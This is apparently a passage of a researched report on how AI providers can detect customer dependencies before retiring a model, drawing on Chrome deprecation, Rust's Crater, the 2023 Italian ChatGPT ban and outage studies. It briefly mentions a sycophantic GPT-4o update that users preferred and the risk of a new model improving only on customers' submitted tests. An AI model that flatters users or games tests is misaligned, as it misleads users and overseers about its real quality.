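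The team ran experiments on a percentage of users, made exceptions for some login systems and let companies opt out. West concludes that releasing a change to a small percentage of users helps reveal bugs, and that contacting site owners directly works but is expensive. He adds that holidays and pandemics are bad times to schedule a change.

Users may not complain when a model's answers get worse, though they usually do when they can't log in to a website. In OpenAI's A/B test before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, users seemed to like the faulty version.

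### Chrome's usage counts and temporary extensions

Before Chrome's engineers remove a feature, they check how often websites use it. According to the *UseCounter Wiki* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser records which features each page uses when it loads, and Google combines these records anonymously. The data can be biased, according to the wiki, because some users, such as those in large companies, have this reporting turned off.

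A low count can also hide heavy reliance. Glazkov (2014) warned in *Going Forward Is Leaving Past Behind* that a rarely used feature might be deeply entrenched in some company's internal system. Suppose a feature appears in 10,000 out of a billion page loads, or 0.001%. Those loads could come from 10,000 people who each opened a page containing a leftover line of code, or from 50 hospital clerks who each opened the same booking screen 200 times.

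When someone raised the possibility of heavy use in one part of the web, the Chrome engineer Rick Byers agreed that it was a problem and said that he and his colleagues had worried about it but had no especially promising practical ideas. Chromium's compatibility principles recommend also considering how many different sites a change affects, how badly it would break them and whether users can opt out. A model provider could likewise count accounts as well as requests, so that one busy customer does not outweigh hundreds of small ones.

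Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* explains that engineers warn developers before turning a feature off by default. Sites that still need the feature can join a deprecation trial to keep using it temporarily. The engineers delete the feature's code once sites no longer rely on it.

This could work well for AI models, because a customer who asks for an extension also tells the provider about the dependency. On the shutdown date, requests would fail by default, but a customer could get three more months by filling in a short form about what they use the model for and what is stopping them from moving. The Pentagon's exemptions from its ban on Claude worked similarly, but were much harder to get.

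Extensions do not help applications that nobody maintains, because nobody will request one. They also require the provider to keep the old model running, and if they are too easy to renew, some customers will never move off it.

### Running both models on the same requests

A provider can try a new model on real requests without changing what users receive. It copies a sample of requests to the new model, returns only the old model's answers, and compares the two models' answers. This roughly doubles the computing needed for the sampled requests, and the provider should get customers' permission to use their text this way.

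Almost every pair of answers will differ, so the provider should start with properties that a program can check, such as the format, the length and whether the model refused. It should also run the old model twice to measure normal variation. Suppose that, for one account, the old model puts its verdict on the first line in 98 of 100 answers, and in 97 when it answers the same requests again, but the new model does so in only 60. The provider can then suspect that this customer may have a problem, even without knowing what the application does, and can show the customer the paired answers.

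This method fails when the important effect lies outside the answer. Comparing texts will not reveal that a bookkeeper checks only the dates, or that a user will miss the old model's warmth. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers, so the test does not show how the conversation would have gone with the new one.

Agents are even harder to compare. If both models can send emails, a customer's client might receive the same message twice, so the provider would have to give the new model simulated tools. Once the two models take different actions, their later steps are no longer comparable.

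Side-by-side runs also miss requests that the provider isn't allowed to read, including most of those sent through Bedrock. And the water utility would supply only four pairs of answers a year.

### Testing a change on other people's software

The developers of Rust, a programming language, can test a risky change on other people's code before they release it. Their tool, Crater, builds every package in Rust's public library and some projects from GitHub, and can run each package's own tests. Comparing the results with and without the change shows which packages it would break. A full run takes five to six days on average, according to *Crater*, a page in the guide for the language's developers.

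In March 2026, Crater tested a change by the contributor TKanX (2026) on 857,798 packages and projects. It found 1,095 regressions, or about one in 783. It also marked 6,184 results as spurious, more than five for each regression. These may have been false alarms, since tests can fail at random.

A Crater run with no regressions does not prove that a change is safe. Crater cannot test companies' private code and does not run on Windows. It also skips many packages, including some that need network access or have unreliable tests.

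Finding a problem early does not guarantee that someone will fix it, either. In *My randline project is tested by Crater*, Chan describes getting a message from a Rust developer saying that a Crater run had found that Chan's package would break with a future release. Chan was pleased that the run had included the package but was in no hurry to fix it, because Chan had stopped working on it for the time being. The run was still useful to Rust's developers, who had identified both the dependency and its owner before the release.

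Chan points out that Crater works because most Rust projects run their tests the same way, and thinks a similar tool would be impossible for a language like Python, where projects run them in many different ways. AI applications have the same problem, and they usually need network access to call a model. Many probably lack tests too, judging by the commits Kim studied.

A model provider would therefore have to ask customers for tests in a standard format. Each test could contain a prompt, a rule for checking the answer and a minimum pass rate. Tursio, for instance, could submit its 110 questions. The provider would run the tests on each candidate model before setting a release date, and send each customer its results.

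If 1,000 customers each submitted 100 tests and the provider ran every test 50 times to allow for random variation, it would need:

1,000 × 100 × 50 = 5,000,000 requests

That is only two and a half times what the online shop with its product descriptions sends in a month, so a large provider could easily handle it. The bigger problem is that organised customers would submit most of the tests, while the water utility, whose prompt's author has left, would probably submit none. The provider would also have to keep the tests from the staff who train its models, or the new model might improve only on those tests.

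### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Developers in other European countries kept their access, so researchers could compare the two groups' public activity on GitHub. ChatGPT was only four months old and much less capable than current models, so the results are weak evidence of how much programmers rely on AI now. The studies are still useful because they reached different conclusions about the effects of the same outage.

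*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined over 8,000 users. Those who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release a new version of their software for two business days, after which the rate recovered. The paper found no clear change in total activity, or among users without an organisation.

The same researchers replaced this paper with a study of over 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to do any recorded work during the first two business days. The researchers suggest that these developers had been losing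 time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They found that output in Italy fell by 6.4%. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

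The length of the study can't fully explain why Bonabi and colleagues' results differ from those of the earlier research. They argue that the earlier research covered too few days to capture the broader effects, but in their own data, output was already about 8% lower in the first week of the ban and almost back to normal in the third. The choice of measure may have contributed, because Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether each person did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much work each person did.

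The ban was also incomplete. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians used VPNs to get around the block. A provider's brownout would have the same problem if customers could switch to a competitor for an hour. They might do so without telling the provider, which would then wrongly conclude that they had not needed the model.

The ban affected more than programming. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

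### What ordinary outages reveal

Unplanned outages have revealed other uses that would be hard to find in a software inventory. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell significantly when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Singapore Management University, where the research was done, puts the drop at about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar drop of 5.6% among retail investors, who trade for themselves.

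These studies show that some investors relied on ChatGPT, but not which ones. Wu's *AIDA* provides more detail, because it uses Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. Wu estimated what happened when Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption:

| Day | Addresses releasing a new trading program, compared with normal | 95% interval |
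|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

During the outages, the programs already running made about as many trades as usual in the two most common strategies. Their owners apparently relied on AI to write new programs but not to run them. Programs made fewer trades of a third type, in which they sell the collateral of borrowers in trouble, but Wu could not establish whether the outages were the cause.

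A provider that looked only for broken applications during a brownout would therefore miss people who depend on the model to build things. It would also have to keep monitoring after the brownout ended, because the second dip came two days after the disruption.

### From a short outage to permanent removal

A short outage can make a dependency look smaller than it is, because people put work off. Over the four days in Wu's table, total releases were about 15% below normal, so the rise on the third day made up for only part of the loss. Some of the missing programs may have come out later.

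*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of delay among ten frequent users in South Korea, who were asked to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study was over. Others accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped polishing emails to a professor. One participant said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment due that week. When a model is withdrawn permanently, users can't postpone work until it returns or choose a convenient week to go without it.

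Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 1,000 claims a day. A one-hour outage delays about 40 claims, and staff clear them by the evening. If the provider removes the model permanently and the insurer needs three weeks to replace it, the backlog grows to 21,000 claims. The outage would reveal the dependency but would give little idea of how much disruption removal would cause.

Users' existing skills can also reduce the effect of a short outage. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, whose output rose by 15% on average when they had an AI assistant. According to Wu's summary, agents who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* treats this as evidence that the assistant had not weakened their skills. But a brief outage cannot show whether agents would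 still be as fast a year after losing the assistant, or how new staff would learn without it.

In other cases, a temporary outage exaggerates the harm of permanent removal, which gives people a reason to find an alternative. A programmer may take a break during a one-hour brownout but would switch to another model if the first were removed permanently.

Most importantly, a brownout leaves users with no model, whereas retirement usually leaves them with a different one. The online shop would fail completely during a brownout, yet it could replace the model in a minute. The bookkeeper would notice a brownout at once, but it would not show that her way of checking for errors doesn't suit the new model. To test for dependencies on a model's behaviour, the provider has to let users try the replacement and then switch back to the old model.

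OpenAI accidentally tested for dependencies when it briefly replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The protest was an accurate warning of how users would react when OpenAI permanently removed the model from ChatGPT six months later.

### The objection to causing failures on purpose

Brownouts deliberately harm paying customers, some of whom may lose work or miss a deadline. Defenders usually reply that an hour-long outage that can be reversed does less harm than a surprise shutdown. The harm also falls mainly on customers who have not yet moved to another model, since other models keep working.

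The reply holds only if enough people learn something from the brownout. Suppose 10,000 customers still use a model, and each loses $20 in a one-hour brownout, for a total of $200,000. Without the brownout, 200 of them would be caught out by the shutdown and lose $10,000 each. The brownout is worthwhile if:

200 × $10,000 × share of the 200 who find and fix the problem in time > $200,000

So at least 10% of the 200 have to act for the brownout to cover its cost. If 30% do, it saves $600,000, but if only 5% do, it saves $100,000, half of what it costs. A provider that sends a vague error message or shuts the model down only a week later could therefore do more harm than good.

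Announcing the brownout in advance makes it fairer and gives careful customers time to prepare. The test still works, because the provider most needs to reach people who don't read its announcements.

For some uses, even an hour without the model could be dangerous. A hospital might use it to decide which patients a doctor should see first, or someone might be talking to a chatbot about suicide. The provider can exempt the critical customers it knows about, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for emergency restrictions, but it can't exempt the unknown ones that a brownout is meant to find.

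These users already need a fallback for ordinary outages, but that doesn't make it safe to add another outage. The provider cannot check whether an unknown hospital's fallback works, and it would share responsibility for any harm during an outage it had scheduled.

The provider can reduce the risk by starting with a shutdown of a few minutes during working hours, when staff are available. In a chat app, it can let people finish conversations they have started. The error message can include a code that immediately restores the account's access. These measures don't protect a patient if the software hides the error and nobody is watching. If the provider cannot rule out such uses, it should first compare the models on copied requests and ask medical software suppliers to test the replacement. It should leave the old model running until they have done so.
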